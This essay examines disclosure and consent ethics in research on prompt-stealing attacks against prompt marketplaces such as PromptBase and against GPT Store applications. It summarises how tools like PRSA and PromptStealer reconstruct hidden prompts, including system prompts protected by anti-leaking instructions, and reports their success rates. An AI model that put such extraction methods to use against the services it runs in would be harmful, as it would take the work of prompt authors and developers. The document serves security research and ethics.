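# Responsible disclosure in security research on commercial generative-AI services and prompt marketplaces

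## How prompts are sold and how researchers attack them

Responsible disclosure is the practice of telling the maker of a product about a security weakness before telling the public. It developed around conventional software, where a researcher reports a bug, the maker releases a patch, and the details come out afterwards. Commercial generative-AI services fit this process less well because some of their weaknesses have no obvious patch and the harm often falls on people other than the maker. Prompt marketplaces, websites where people sell the text instructions that steer AI models, are a clear example. An attack on one harms an individual seller, who can rarely fix the weakness alone.

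A prompt is the text a user gives a generative model to tell it what to produce. Prompts for image models usually have a subject, which names what the picture should show, and modifiers, which are short phrases that set its style, medium or lighting. In "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest, diffuse lighting, fantasy", everything before the first comma is the subject. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, analysed 61,467 pairs of prompts and images from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures. On average, a prompt had 11 modifiers, and the subject took up only 56 of its 237 characters. When they removed the modifiers from one prompt, the model drew a plain treasure chest instead of an ornate one.

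A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that a developer writes once and the model receives before every conversation. It makes a general model behave as, for example, a travel planner or a maths tutor.

Finding a good prompt takes time and trial and error, because it is hard to predict what each phrase will do. The designers of OctoSQL, an open-source software project, spent about $30 on image queries to arrive at a logo. *Prompt stealing* (2024), a plain-language account from the German research centre CISPA, gives this work as the reason a market exists, since a buyer can pay a few euros to skip it.

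### Marketplaces and application stores

PromptBase is the best-known prompt marketplace. The prompt author uploads a prompt, and the site advertises it with a showcase example but hides the text until someone pays. For an image prompt, the showcase is one or more sample pictures. For a text prompt, as Yang, Li and colleagues describe in *PRSA* (2025), it is a general description, a category, the model version and a single sample input with its output, and the buyer usually cannot try the prompt first. After paying, the buyer receives the text and can reuse it with a new subject or product name.

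Single prompts are cheap. Shen and colleagues estimated that PromptBase's top 50 sellers sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for $186,525, a little over $4 each. The catalogue has grown since. Yang and colleagues put it at more than 130,000 prompts, and G2's *Prompbase*, a third-party directory entry from mid-2026 and so a weaker source, puts it above 310,000. The G2 entry also lists a 20% commission on marketplace sales and no fee on sales through an author's direct link. In February 2026, PromptBase (2026) announced an optional subscription alongside single sales. Subscribers pay $14 or $19 a month for ten downloads, and the author earns $1.00 per download.

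Application stores sell the use of a prompt rather than the prompt itself. When Yang and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT Store, developers built applications called GPTs around a system prompt and uploaded them. Visitors could read a short description and have a limited number of free conversations, but they never saw the system prompt, even after paying. A marketplace prompt is secret only from people who have not bought it, and each sale gives a stranger a copy, whereas a system prompt has to stay hidden from the application's own users for as long as the application runs.

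### Why outputs reveal prompts

Both businesses show outputs to people who have not seen the prompt, and an output carries traces of the prompt that shaped it. Yang and colleagues write the process as $y = F(p, x)$: the model $F$ takes the prompt $p$ and the user's input $x$ and returns the output $y$. If the prompt demands a chatty tone, emoji and tags, the advertisement that comes back will have all of them, and a reader can work backwards. The usual measure of such traces is mutual information,

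$$I(P;Y) = H(P) - H(P \mid Y),$$

where $H(P)$ is the uncertainty about the prompt before anyone sees the output and $H(P \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. When Yang and colleagues computed it for their own attacks, the successful ones tended to have higher values. They expect failure where the output mostly follows the user's input, as in simple question answering, because then it holds little of the prompt to read off. Sellers are in a bind here. A showcase sells a prompt by displaying what is special about it, and that same detail is what an attacker needs.

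Prompt stealing is researchers' term for reconstructing a prompt from its outputs. It differs from prompt leaking, in which an attacker types a message designed to trick an application into printing its system prompt. Leaking requires a conversation with the application, so it doesn't work on a marketplace listing, and developers can make it harder by adding instructions that tell the model to refuse. Such instructions do much less against stealing, since the attacker can work from ordinary outputs. The distinction is not always clear in practice. For attacks on GPTs, Yang and colleagues also considered asking the application to describe itself, which is closer to questioning the application than to studying its outputs.

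### Four attacks

Shen and colleagues built PromptStealer, a tool for stealing image prompts. One part describes the subject of a picture, and the other picks modifiers from a list of 7,672 known phrases. They trained it on four fifths of the Lexica collection and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the recovered prompts reached a similarity in meaning of 0.70 with the originals, against 0.52 for CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that guesses prompts from pictures. Two raters compared the regenerated images with ten targets and gave PromptStealer 4.45 out of 5 for likeness, against 2.95 for CLIP Interrogator. The team then tested PromptStealer on ten prompts for sale at PromptBase and a second marketplace, PromptDB. Similarity in meaning fell to 0.63 and the overlap in modifiers fell from 0.43 to 0.22, although the human rating was still 4.05. This test shows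 that the attack can work on prompts for sale, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it would succeed.

Yang and colleagues attacked text prompts, on a larger scale. They bought 360 from PromptBase, 20 in each of 18 categories, half written for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4, two of OpenAI's older language models. Their tool, PRSA, infers a prompt from the single input-output example on its listing. It first drafts the prompt, using public prompts in the same category to identify features, such as tone or structure, that a naive guess tends to miss. It then removes words specific to the example, so that a prompt inferred from an advertisement for a phone also works for a laptop.

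An attack counted as a success if the stolen prompt's outputs met set thresholds for similarity to the original prompt's outputs in meaning, syntax and structure. PRSA succeeded on 31.7% of the GPT-3.5 prompts and 46.1% of the GPT-4 prompts, compared with 8.3% and 17.8% for the best earlier method. A stolen prompt could therefore count as a working substitute even if its wording differed a good deal from the original's.

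Stealing a prompt cost much less than buying one. Yang and colleagues spent between $0.05 and $0.08 per stolen GPT-3.5 prompt, against an average price of $3.77, and between $0.48 and $0.51 per GPT-4 prompt, against $4.15. They divided their total spending by the number of successes, so these figures include the cost of failed attempts. The higher figure in each range also includes rented computing. The gap is smaller for prompts whose authors have joined PromptBase's subscription, because a subscriber who uses all ten downloads pays $1.40 to $1.90 for each.

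PRSA was even more successful on applications. Yang and colleagues tested it on 100 popular GPTs described as having instructions against leaking, and it succeeded on 52% of them, compared with 31% for PLEAK, an automated leaking attack. One target was Math, an educational GPT with more than a million conversations. The inferred prompt revealed an Easter egg that the official description does not mention, and the developers confirmed it.

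*Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prometheus, a tool for stealing image prompts that needs no training of its own. It draws some of its candidate modifiers from descriptions of the showcase image, tests them on an open image model running on the attacker's machine, and keeps those that bring the output closer to the showcase. The search sends no queries to the commercial image service, so the service's operator cannot detect it. Zhao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 showcase examples from two marketplaces, PromptBase and AIFrog. Prometheus succeeded in 54.2% to 62.5% of cases, depending on the local model, and PromptStealer in at most 37.5%. An attempt counted as successful if the recovered text scored above 0.8 for similarity to the real prompt, regardless of how the resulting image looked.

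These rates measure different things, and some may be poor measures. In *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues argued that the usual scores for image prompts overstate what attackers get. They found that one common score, which compares a stolen prompt with the picture made from it, barely tracks whether the prompt or the picture resembles the original. They also ran earlier attacks on 1,000 pairs from Lexica. The attacks without access to the image model's internals, including PromptStealer, recovered more of the original wording than ordinary captioning tools did, but the resulting pictures were no closer to the target in content or style. In their main comparison, PromptStealer scored higher than CLIP Interrogator on text similarity (0.69 to 0.50) but slightly lower on image similarity (0.75 to 0.77) and style (0.46 to 0.50). They concluded that most of the recovered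 words matter little to the image.

Their replacement, Prompt Significance, gives a high score only when text and picture both match:

$$PS = T \times \frac{S_{\text{stolen}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

$T$ is the similarity between the text of the stolen and original prompts. Each $S$ is the similarity between the target picture and one of three others: a picture made from the stolen prompt, an average unrelated picture, or a new picture made from the original prompt. The fraction is 0 when the stolen prompt's picture is no more similar to the target than an average unrelated picture is, and 1 when it is as similar as the new picture from the original prompt.

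Deng and colleagues then built their own attack, PromptThief. It trains a model to favour the words that matter most to the image and refines the result with 30 to 67 queries to the target model. On ten prompts from commercial marketplaces, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the target, it scored 0.47 on Prompt Significance, compared with 0.27 for PromptStealer. The researchers put the average cost of one attack at 27 cents, against an average prompt price of $3.99. This excludes about $357 for one-off training, which an attacker would recoup after roughly 100 prompts.

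The criticism of PromptStealer is persuasive, although it is hard to square with the human ratings that Shen and colleagues collected, which covered only ten images. The case for PromptThief is weaker, because the tool chooses its final prompt using the same style score that Deng and colleagues then use to grade it. They did not test PRSA or Prometheus. The headline rate for Prometheus is based only on text similarity, and in Deng and colleagues' tests that kind of score rose without the pictures getting better, but Zhao and colleagues also report closer images.

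These figures come from tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Stable Diffusion 1.4, DALL-E 3 and models of similar age, which newer models have since replaced, so they are not current success rates. It is unclear whether the attacks would succeed more or less often today. PRSA did better on GPT-4 prompts than on GPT-3.5 prompts, which suggests that stronger models help the attacker, but PromptStealer did somewhat worse on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out after Shen and colleagues had gathered their training data.

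### Coordinated disclosure and its rivals

A researcher with results like these has to decide whom to tell, and when. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing it. The finder is whoever discovers the flaw, and the vendor is the organisation that makes or runs the affected product. If the finder cannot reach the vendor, or many vendors share the flaw, a third party called a coordinator, such as a national computer emergency response team, can pass on reports and help the finder and vendors agree on a publication date.

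Usually, the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor confirms it and works on a mitigation (a change that removes the flaw or reduces the harm it can do), and then one or both publish. The time between the private report and publication is the disclosure window. Finders often set its length in advance so that a vendor cannot delay publication indefinitely by doing nothing.

Many people in the field now prefer the term "coordinated disclosure" to the older "responsible disclosure", which implies that anyone who chooses differently is irresponsible. The alternatives, full disclosure and non-disclosure, have serious defenders. Full disclosure means publishing every detail immediately. Its supporters hold that users deserve to know what they are exposed to and that vendors fix flaws fastest under public pressure, but attackers learn of the flaw on the same day as everyone else. Non-disclosure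 means that the finder tells nobody, or tells only the vendor and promises silence. This gives attackers no information, but it protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw or if the vendor fixes it without being pushed.

Prompt stealing does not fit these roles well. With an ordinary software bug, one vendor usually controls the code and can patch it. With a showcase, the marketplace decides how much to display, the AI vendor supplies the model whose outputs reveal the prompt, and the prompt author wrote the text that needs protecting. None of them can remove the flaw alone, though each can change something. Keeping the flaw secret also helps less than it would with an ordinary bug, because anyone can already study the showcase examples.

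### Who is affected

Prompt theft hurts the prompt's author most directly. An attacker gets the prompt for almost nothing and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, can then offer it on another site. The marketplace loses its commission on the sale and may lose customers to the site that carries the copy. An AI vendor's loss is less direct unless, like OpenAI, it also runs the store. Yang and colleagues mention reputational and operational risks for companies that run prompt services.

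Yang, Zhao, Deng and their respective colleagues each list the parties with a stake in their work, but none includes the people who buy prompts. Yet a buyer who paid $4 for a distinctive style loses part of its value once copies circulate, and someone who buys a stolen prompt on a second site may not know where it came from.

Artists are the least involved in the sale of prompts, although many image prompts depend on them. The illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name is the most common artist modifier in the Lexica collection, appearing 11,552 times, and artists' names make up about 14% of the modifiers in an average prompt. Shen and colleagues found that removing those names greatly changes how a picture looks. An artist can thus have a stake in a prompt that somebody else wrote and sold. Zhao and colleagues warn that prompt extraction also threatens artists with no connection to a marketplace,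 because an attacker could take a picture an artist has posted, extract a prompt that describes its style, and generate unlimited imitations.

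## What claims a prompt author has

A prompt author who finds their work in a research paper might object on four grounds, and a researcher can respect one of these claims while harming another. Copyright covers the prompt's wording, while secrecy covers what the prompt reveals, even if someone rewords it. Contract covers whatever the researcher promised when joining a marketplace or buying from it. The author also has a commercial interest in not losing sales, whether or not any law protects it.

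### Copyright in the wording

In the United States, copyright covers original expression that a human has written down or otherwise recorded. The bar for originality is low, but several rules count against prompts. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself or procedures and methods. If an idea has only one practical form of words, anyone may use those words. Anyone may also use stock elements and short, commonplace phrases. *Copyrightability of AI Prompts* (Behr, Nimonaj and colleagues, 2025), a report for the International Trademark Association, describes a general understanding among US lawyers that prompts do not qualify, mainly because they are functional and brief.

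Behr and colleagues leave an opening for unusual prompts. In Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands (2017), the Supreme Court held that designs on cheerleading uniforms could be copyrighted even though the uniforms served a practical purpose. By the same reasoning, a prompt as original as a haiku or a limerick might qualify even though its purpose is to instruct a machine. Behr and colleagues call this a stretch, and apparently nobody has tried it in court. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a work of legal scholarship, takes a similar view of sufficiently expressive prompts but adds that a user can paste an entire book into a prompt, and any copyright in that part belongs to the book's author.

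Long text prompts with characters or passages of sample prose probably have the best chance of copyright protection, and image prompts have less. In the Lexica prompts that Shen and colleagues analysed, the modifier "artstation" appeared 46,357 times and "highly detailed" 26,818 times. Nobody can own phrases like these, but an author could still claim their selection and arrangement, since copyright can cover an original combination of unprotected parts. Suing would take a lot of effort over prompts that mostly sell for about $4, because a US author needs a registration decision from the Copyright Office before going to court.

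The best-known official statement about prompts, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), addresses who owns the output rather than claims to the prompt itself. The Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the Office's examples, a generated picture of a cat. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, or the stray human hand that appeared in the image.

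The Office was less definite about the text of prompts. It compared them to instructions that convey unprotectable ideas but accepted that some might contain "expressive elements", according to the press report *AI prompt results aren't protected by copyright, says US Copyright Office*. Two years earlier, the Office had written in a footnote to its 2023 registration guidance that "some prompts may be sufficiently creative to be protected by copyright", as quoted by the legal publisher Conventus Law.

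The conclusion about outputs still matters to prompt authors because it affects their showcases. PromptBase's *Prompt Submission Guidelines* require sellers to submit raw model outputs as examples, with no cropping, filters or captions. These are mostly pictures made by prompting alone, which in the Office's view have no copyright. A US seller therefore probably cannot use copyright to stop a researcher from reprinting a showcase image, unless a person's own work, such as an uploaded drawing, is still visible in it.

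US courts have not yet ruled on the text of a prompt. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter, which left in place the rule that an AI system cannot be the author of a work. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) noted that Allen v. Perlmutter was pending in a federal court in Colorado in May 2026. That case concerns an artist's attempt to register an image he made with Midjourney, an image generator. According to FKKS's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, the government argues that the artist's prompts were ideas he communicated to a system, which then made its own expressive choices. A ruling that adopted this position would not decide who owns a prompt's text, but it would support the argument that a prompt is only an idea.

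A Shanghai court has ruled that the text of a plaintiff's Midjourney prompts had no copyright, in a judgment that McCarthy Tétrault's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) dates to November 6, 2025. The plaintiff had written six sets of prompts, including instructions for Art Nouveau illustrations and hand-drawn manuscripts on papyrus. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court*, the plaintiff found that another account had entered identical prompts and produced similar images. It argued that its prompts were literary works, comparable to screenplays or stage design documents. The ruling has no force outside China, but it is discouraging for image-prompt authors elsewhere because the plaintiff lost even though the wording was identical. Someone complaining about an approximate reconstruction would have a weaker case.

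### Secrecy of the content

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can cover what a prompt does as well as its wording, so in principle it suits prompts better than copyright. But the US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper. Someone who works out a prompt from a lawfully obtained output has probably not broken that law, unless they had promised not to try.

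A marketplace prompt is a weak secret, since every buyer gets a copy. *Protect Your Prompts* (2023), a proposal for technical safeguards, describes a prompt as effectively in the public domain once its author has sold it. That is true in practice, but a sale does not cancel whatever legal rights the author has. The proposal also claims that easy copying has prevented a market from forming, which PromptBase's growth since then contradicts.

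To keep listings from giving prompts away, PromptBase declines any prompt that a user could quickly reproduce from the title or example outputs. A tool that reconstructs prompts from example outputs can make a prompt easy to reproduce after PromptBase has approved it, through no fault of the seller. The rule made sense when the only threat was a person guessing.

Secrecy is a stronger claim for a system prompt, because even paying users never receive a copy. An author who has posted a prompt on prompts.chat, a free sharing site, can no longer claim secrecy for it. Under the site's *Terms of Service*, anyone who submits a prompt also irrevocably gives up copyright in it, as far as the law allows, and others may use it without credit.

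### Contract and marketplace terms

A contract can forbid things that copyright and trade-secret law allow, including resale and reverse engineering, but it binds only those who agree to it. If a buyer breaks the terms and posts a prompt online, the author has no contract claim against a stranger who reads the post.

PromptBase gives each buyer a perpetual, worldwide licence to use the prompt commercially. Its summary of what a purchase includes does not cover publication or reverse engineering, so a researcher would have to check the full terms and conditions. Shen and colleagues report that, under the marketplace terms they examined, the author still owns a prompt after someone buys it. Zhao and colleagues add that PromptBase explicitly prohibits stealing and reselling prompts.

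PromptBase's rules for sellers are more detailed. The company uses AI to compare each new submission with existing listings and bans anyone who tries to relist another seller's prompt. It allows prompts with similar ideas if the text differs, but it declines submissions from people who systematically recreate other sellers' prompts with minor variations, which goes further than copyright normally would. These rules govern what people may list on PromptBase and do not address whether a researcher may print a prompt in a paper.

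ProPrompt, a much less well-known store, is stricter with buyers. Its *Pricing & Plans* gives them a revocable, non-transferable licence and no ownership. Buyers may not copy or modify prompts, reverse-engineer any part of the service, or distribute its content without an agreement. The store offers an educational licence that permits research, but the ban on distribution would still make it hard to publish a prompt in full.

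Some sellers try to extend these promises to people who never see the prompt. Photo Booth FX's *Prompt Licensing Overview* includes a clause that customers can paste into contracts with their own clients. Under the clause, the client, who receives only finished images, agrees not to reverse-engineer the prompts behind them. Someone who later sees one of those images on the client's website has not agreed to this.

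A visitor to a marketplace may not have agreed to its terms. Prompts.chat, like many websites, treats using the site as acceptance of its terms. US courts are generally reluctant to enforce such terms against people who had no clear notice of them, but a researcher who created an account and ticked a box to accept them would find it hard to deny having agreed.

### The interest in not losing sales

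The law generally does not protect a seller from competition. If a rival studies a prompt's outputs and writes a different prompt that works as well, the original author may lose customers and have no legal complaint. That loss is probably what most authors care about. Deng and colleagues point out that marketplaces sell prompts as reusable templates, and PromptBase accepts almost nothing else. Buyers want the style and have little reason to care about the exact words, so copyright is least useful for the part of a prompt that sells.

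People can also feel wronged by copying when no sale is at stake. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of the video generator Sora, found that users treated prompts as "creative capital" and warned each other to protect them. One complained, "That's my exact prompt!" Such comments are evidence that a prompt author may object to publication even without a legal case, though they do not establish a right.

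### Does prompt stealing infringe intellectual property?

Shen and colleagues argue that prompt stealing infringes intellectual property rights. They reason that writing prompts takes significant human effort, which brings prompts close to what copyright traditionally protects, works that humans create and fix in a tangible form. They add that marketplaces such as PromptBase and PromptSea state that prompts belong to their creators.

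The argument from effort confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one. Copyright requires a human author, but hard work does not make a work original. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court denied copyright to a telephone directory's alphabetical listings despite the labour of collecting them. Shen and colleagues support the argument by citing, among other sources, a law firm's note about an artwork that the Copyright Office refused to register despite more than 600 prompt iterations. That refusal concerned an output, not a prompt, but it hardly supports the idea that effort earns protection. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument from price, citing a $15 prompt as an example of valuable intellectual property. Buyers' willingness to pay a high price does not show that the seller has an exclusive right to the prompt.

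The marketplaces' statements support only part of the argument. They establish that the marketplaces do not claim ownership of the prompts and that buyers do not acquire it, but they cannot create a copyright where the law grants none or bind anyone who never accepted the terms.

Even if a prompt has copyright protection and its author owns the copyright, stealing it would infringe only if the stolen version reproduced enough of the original expression. PRSA, the attack by Yang and colleagues, could succeed without doing that. Even a close match would be an unusual case, because the attacker worked backwards from the prompt's output without seeing the original text, and it is unclear how a court would treat that.

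Prompt stealing may still infringe copyright if the prompt is expressive and the reconstruction follows its wording closely, and it may breach a contract if the attacker accepted terms that prohibit it. In fairness, Shen and colleagues published in August 2024, before both the Copyright Office's report on outputs and the Shanghai ruling, and acknowledged that the law was changing quickly. Their warning about damage to the marketplaces' business does not depend on the legal claim.

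### Three cases

A researcher who buys a prompt and publishes it in full affects all four claims. If the prompt is copyrighted, the researcher has copied all of it and would probably have to rely on fair use, the US exception that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and research. One factor in fair use is the effect on the work's market. Behr and colleagues expected owners to struggle on that factor because few people write a text to sell it as a prompt, but PromptBase sellers do. The contract matters more. ProPrompt's terms would forbid publishing the prompt, whereas PromptBase's grant of "commercial use" may or may not cover publication. Anyone could already buy the secret for a few dollars, but the paper makes it free, and each reader is a possible lost sale.

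If a researcher infers the prompt from a free showcase and publishes the inference, the prompt author's copyright claim is weak unless the wording closely matches the original. Secrecy offers little protection, because the author chose to display the output. A researcher who has not accepted the marketplace's terms may owe nothing under contract. Yet the author's sales could suffer as much as in the first case, because a working substitute competes with the original whatever its wording. Of the three cases, this one has the widest gap between legal risk and actual harm. It is also rarer in research than it sounds, because a researcher needs the original prompt to measure how close the inference came, and buying it means accepting the marketplace's terms.

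In the third case, the researcher infers a GPT's system prompt and prints only a description of what it does. This raises almost no copyright issue, because the description puts ideas in the researcher's own words. The main concern is secrecy, because a description can reveal the valuable part. One sentence would be enough to give away the Easter egg in the Math GPT, for example. Users of a GPT accept OpenAI's terms, but that contract is with OpenAI, so the developer who loses the secret may be unable to enforce it. The effect on sales depends on how detailed the description is. A competitor would learn nothing from "It tutors students in algebra", but might be able to build a rival from a list of the steps the application follows.

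### What a researcher owes beyond the law

A prompt's author may lose sales because of a paper and gains nothing from it, however the legal questions are settled. The sums are small but may matter to the author. Shen and colleagues estimate that PromptBase's top 50 sellers averaged about $415 a month each in sales. Most sellers presumably made less. The author also spent time and money on something the researcher is about to give away. That effort does not create copyright, but it is a reasonable ground for moral concern.

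This concern has limits. Sellers choose to advertise with showcases, and competitors may imitate a style. Image prompts often borrow artists' names and stock phrases, so their authors have a weak moral claim to exclusive control over the resulting look. These points justify studying and discussing prompts without treating them as private property, but not printing a working prompt when the finding would be just as clear without it.

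Not every legal claim creates an equally strong moral duty. A term against reverse engineering may bind a researcher, and breaking it can have consequences, but an author's wish to hide a weakness is not a good reason for the researcher to keep quiet about it. Other authors use the same kind of showcase and need to know how much it reveals.

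## Consent to publish an example

Researchers don't need to print anyone's prompt to warn prompt authors that showcases can reveal their work. Papers on prompt stealing usually print a few anyway, because a success rate means little to readers who haven't seen a stolen prompt beside the original. The person who wrote the original may still be selling it. Papers often fail to separate the narrow question of whether researchers should ask that person first from other things researchers do before and after an experiment.

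### Five separate acts

When researchers write that they "obtained consent" or "disclosed responsibly", they may mean any of these:

- Giving notice: telling a prompt author or marketplace that research is going to happen.
- Asking leave to test: requesting permission to run an attack on a prompt or service.
- Reporting a result: telling the people concerned what the attack recovered.
- Asking leave to print an example: requesting permission to show particular words or pictures in a paper.
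- Asking leave to put a working copy online: requesting permission to host something that does the same job as the original.

Notice and reports only inform the recipient, who can respond, perhaps by changing a listing, but cannot stop the work. The recipient can refuse a request for permission, and agreeing to one request does not mean agreeing to another. A seller who thanks a researcher for a report has not agreed to appear in the paper. A seller who allows tests on a public showcase may still object to publication of the hidden prompt. A developer who does not mind a printed excerpt may well object to a replica, because anyone can use it immediately, without knowing anything about prompts, for as long as it stays online.

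### The Menlo Report's four principles

Computer-security researchers often justify such choices by citing the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, which covers medical and behavioural research on human subjects, to studies of computer systems. These studies can affect people the researchers never meet.

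Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, normally by asking for their informed and voluntary consent. The Menlo Report extends this respect to people who are affected by a study without being its subjects. This includes prompt authors, because researchers study the text they sell rather than the authors themselves. The principle supports asking them for permission to test their prompts, print them and host copies, or at least notifying them where asking is impractical.

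Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing likely harms against likely benefits. It is the main reason to report a result, since an author who is unaware of a weakness cannot respond to it. It also gives researchers a reason to leave out a damaging example even when its author has agreed to its use.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. When a paper exposes one seller's prompt to warn thousands of others, that seller bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to other people. Justice therefore supports reporting to individual authors as well as companies, and asking a hobbyist's permission as readily as OpenAI's.

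Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to follow laws and contracts and to be open about their methods and results. It supports asking permission to test a service when the terms require it. It also favours publication, which is a reason to limit the control that anyone asked for consent has over a paper.

Yang and colleagues cite beneficence as the reason for their reports to companies and authors, and respect for persons as the basis for their treatment of volunteers in a user study. Deng and colleagues apply all four principles. They take respect for persons to mean avoiding private or personal data, and they consider sellers under justice, acknowledging that researchers have more power than independent prompt creators. Their reading of respect for persons seems too narrow, because it doesn't require researchers to ask sellers for consent when a prompt is on sale and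 therefore not private. The principle is about people's control over decisions that affect them, and printing a prompt affects its author however the researchers obtained it.

### What the four papers report

| Paper | Notice before research | Leave to test | Report of results | Leave to print | Leave to host a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | None reported | None reported | PromptBase, OpenAI, OpenGPT and all developers concerned | Yes, for rewritten examples | Yes, for two GPTs |
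| Zhao and colleagues | All prompt creators | Authors and platforms, for "scientific use" | Promised on acceptance of the paper | Not reported separately | No copy hosted |
| Deng and colleagues | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | No copy hosted |
| Shen and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Lexica and marketplaces, including PromptBase and PromptSea | None reported | No copy hosted |

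Yang and colleagues took the most care over printed examples. Before publication, they shared their findings with PromptBase, OpenAI, a third provider called OpenGPT, and the developers of every prompt and application in the study. They rewrote the purchased prompts before printing them, either paraphrasing what a prompt did in different wording and structure or altering it heavily to remove identifying and proprietary parts. They then sent the rewritten examples to the prompts' authors for review and obtained explicit permission to publish them.

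For the GPTs, Yang and colleagues withheld the recovered system prompts and built working replicas instead. On their demonstration site, they call these "pirated versions" and describe them as strictly for academic, non-commercial use. The two originals are Math and Global Travel Planner, a travel application with more than 10,000 conversations. The developers of both confirmed the recovered prompts were accurate and allowed the replicas.

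Withholding a prompt's text gives it limited protection if researchers host a replica, because the replica runs on the recovered prompt and a visitor could try to extract it. A developer deciding whether to allow a replica needs to know about this risk, how long the replica will stay up, and whether the researchers will remove it on request. Yang and colleagues do not report agreeing on any of these points.

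They do not mention giving notice before the tests either, and there is a decent reason to skip it. A seller who knew an attack was coming could change the showcase, and the results would no longer describe ordinary listings.

Zhao and colleagues report more contact beforehand, but they describe it in two ways. In their introduction, they say that prompt engineers and platforms gave prior consent to "scientific use" of the showcases and the collected data. In their ethics section, they say that before the research they "made responsible disclosure and notified all the prompt creators". Notification is not consent, and before the experiments they could have disclosed only a plan. Getting consent from everyone would have been manageable, because the 24 showcase examples came from eight sets, each in its own style, and there may have been no more than eight sellers to ask.

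It is also unclear whether "scientific use" included printing. Zhao and colleagues print a prompt from PromptBase next to the images it produced. They print another target prompt, about two Mickey Mice talking in a concert hall, in a comparison of several attacks, and it appears to come from the prompts on sale. They do not mention rewriting either prompt or asking separately for permission to print it. A seller could reasonably have taken "scientific use" to mean measurement. The bibliography also identifies two PromptBase sellers by username, citing their showcases as examples of images covered with puzzle patterns or watermarks. Those listings are public, and the paper does not present them as targets, but a seller with a small shop might still be surprised to find it in a paper about theft.

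Deng and colleagues do not report notifying sellers or marketplaces or asking for their consent. They rely on having bought their commercial prompts lawfully, under the marketplaces' terms, and say that they reproduce no proprietary prompt. They also keep the purchased examples out of their public data because the sellers might have intellectual property concerns. Their appendix nevertheless includes figures captioned as examples from PromptHero and PromptBase, and the PromptBase caption explains how to spot the word chunks that match the original prompt. These figures do not necessarily contradict the researchers' statement, since they "selected or purchased" the ten marketplace prompts, and some may have been free. But if a prompt was for sale, marking the correct parts of a reconstruction would reveal much of the original without printing it.

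Shen and colleagues told companies about their findings but do not report contacting any prompt author. They print two traded prompts in full, one for a lighthouse in a storm from PromptDB and one for a spaceship from PromptBase, each beside its reconstruction. They do not mention rewriting the prompts or getting permission to print them, and they do not name PromptDB among the marketplaces they reported to. Most of their other examples come from Lexica, where anyone could already read the prompts for free. Printing those prompts does not deprive anyone of a sale, so the lack of individual permission matters much less.

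The two papers with no sign of consent from prompt authors did limited damage, if any. Shen and colleagues exposed two prompts, and Deng and colleagues perhaps fewer. But buying a prompt gives the buyer at most permission to use it, and a report to a marketplace may never reach the seller. Yang and colleagues show that asking prompt authors for permission is feasible even in a study of several hundred prompts, because they needed it only for the few they printed.

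### The argument for asking

The case for consent rests on three claims about the example and one about conduct:

1. The prompt's author has an interest in the example.
2. Printing it can damage that interest.
3. The researchers can show their result without it.
4. People should not damage someone else's interest without that person's agreement when they can achieve their purpose another way.

If all four are true, researchers should either get the author's agreement or leave the example out.

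The first claim does not depend on who legally owns the prompt. The prompt's author may want to keep selling it, or to avoid a reputation for writing prompts that are easy to steal. Both are ordinary interests that a decent stranger would consider.

There is little evidence for the second claim, since none of the four papers measures lost sales after publication. The closest thing to a commercial effect is Math's fall from third to eleventh place in the GPT Store's education category, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the developers changing the application's link. Buyers of $4 prompts probably do not read security conference proceedings. Still, a published prompt stays public and searchable permanently, and its author cannot withdraw it. The likely loss is small, which suggests that the duty is small too. Emailing the prompt's author for permission, and choosing another example if the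 author refuses, takes little effort.

The third claim holds for statistics. PRSA's success rates would be just as informative if no purchased prompt appeared in the paper. The claim is weaker for qualitative findings, such as the observation that a reconstruction captures a prompt's tone but misses its structure, because readers need to see text to judge them. Even then, researchers can usually show a prompt that is already public, write one themselves or pay someone to write one. These substitutes are somewhat less realistic. PromptStealer recovered fewer modifiers from prompts on sale than from Lexica prompts, so a paper illustrated only with Lexica examples would make the attack look more effective than it was.

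This argument covers only printing an example. It does not show that researchers need permission to run a test or publish a success rate. They do need permission to publish a working copy, and the case for it is stronger because a copy can take users directly from the original and is almost never needed to make the researchers' point.

### Does consent give sellers a veto?

The most serious worry about requiring consent is that it lets people suppress bad news. A marketplace that learns its showcases are insecure has a reason to refuse every request, and so does an author whose best-selling prompt proved easy to copy.

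If a prompt's author refuses consent, researchers should remove the example but can keep the rest of the paper. Even if Yang and colleagues had asked every author whose prompt they bought, and all had refused, they could still have reported PRSA's success rates, described the categories in which it did best and explained why showcases reveal so much. It also helps to send authors only the example, as Yang and colleagues describe doing with their revised examples, so that authors can comment on it without being asked to review the paper's conclusions.

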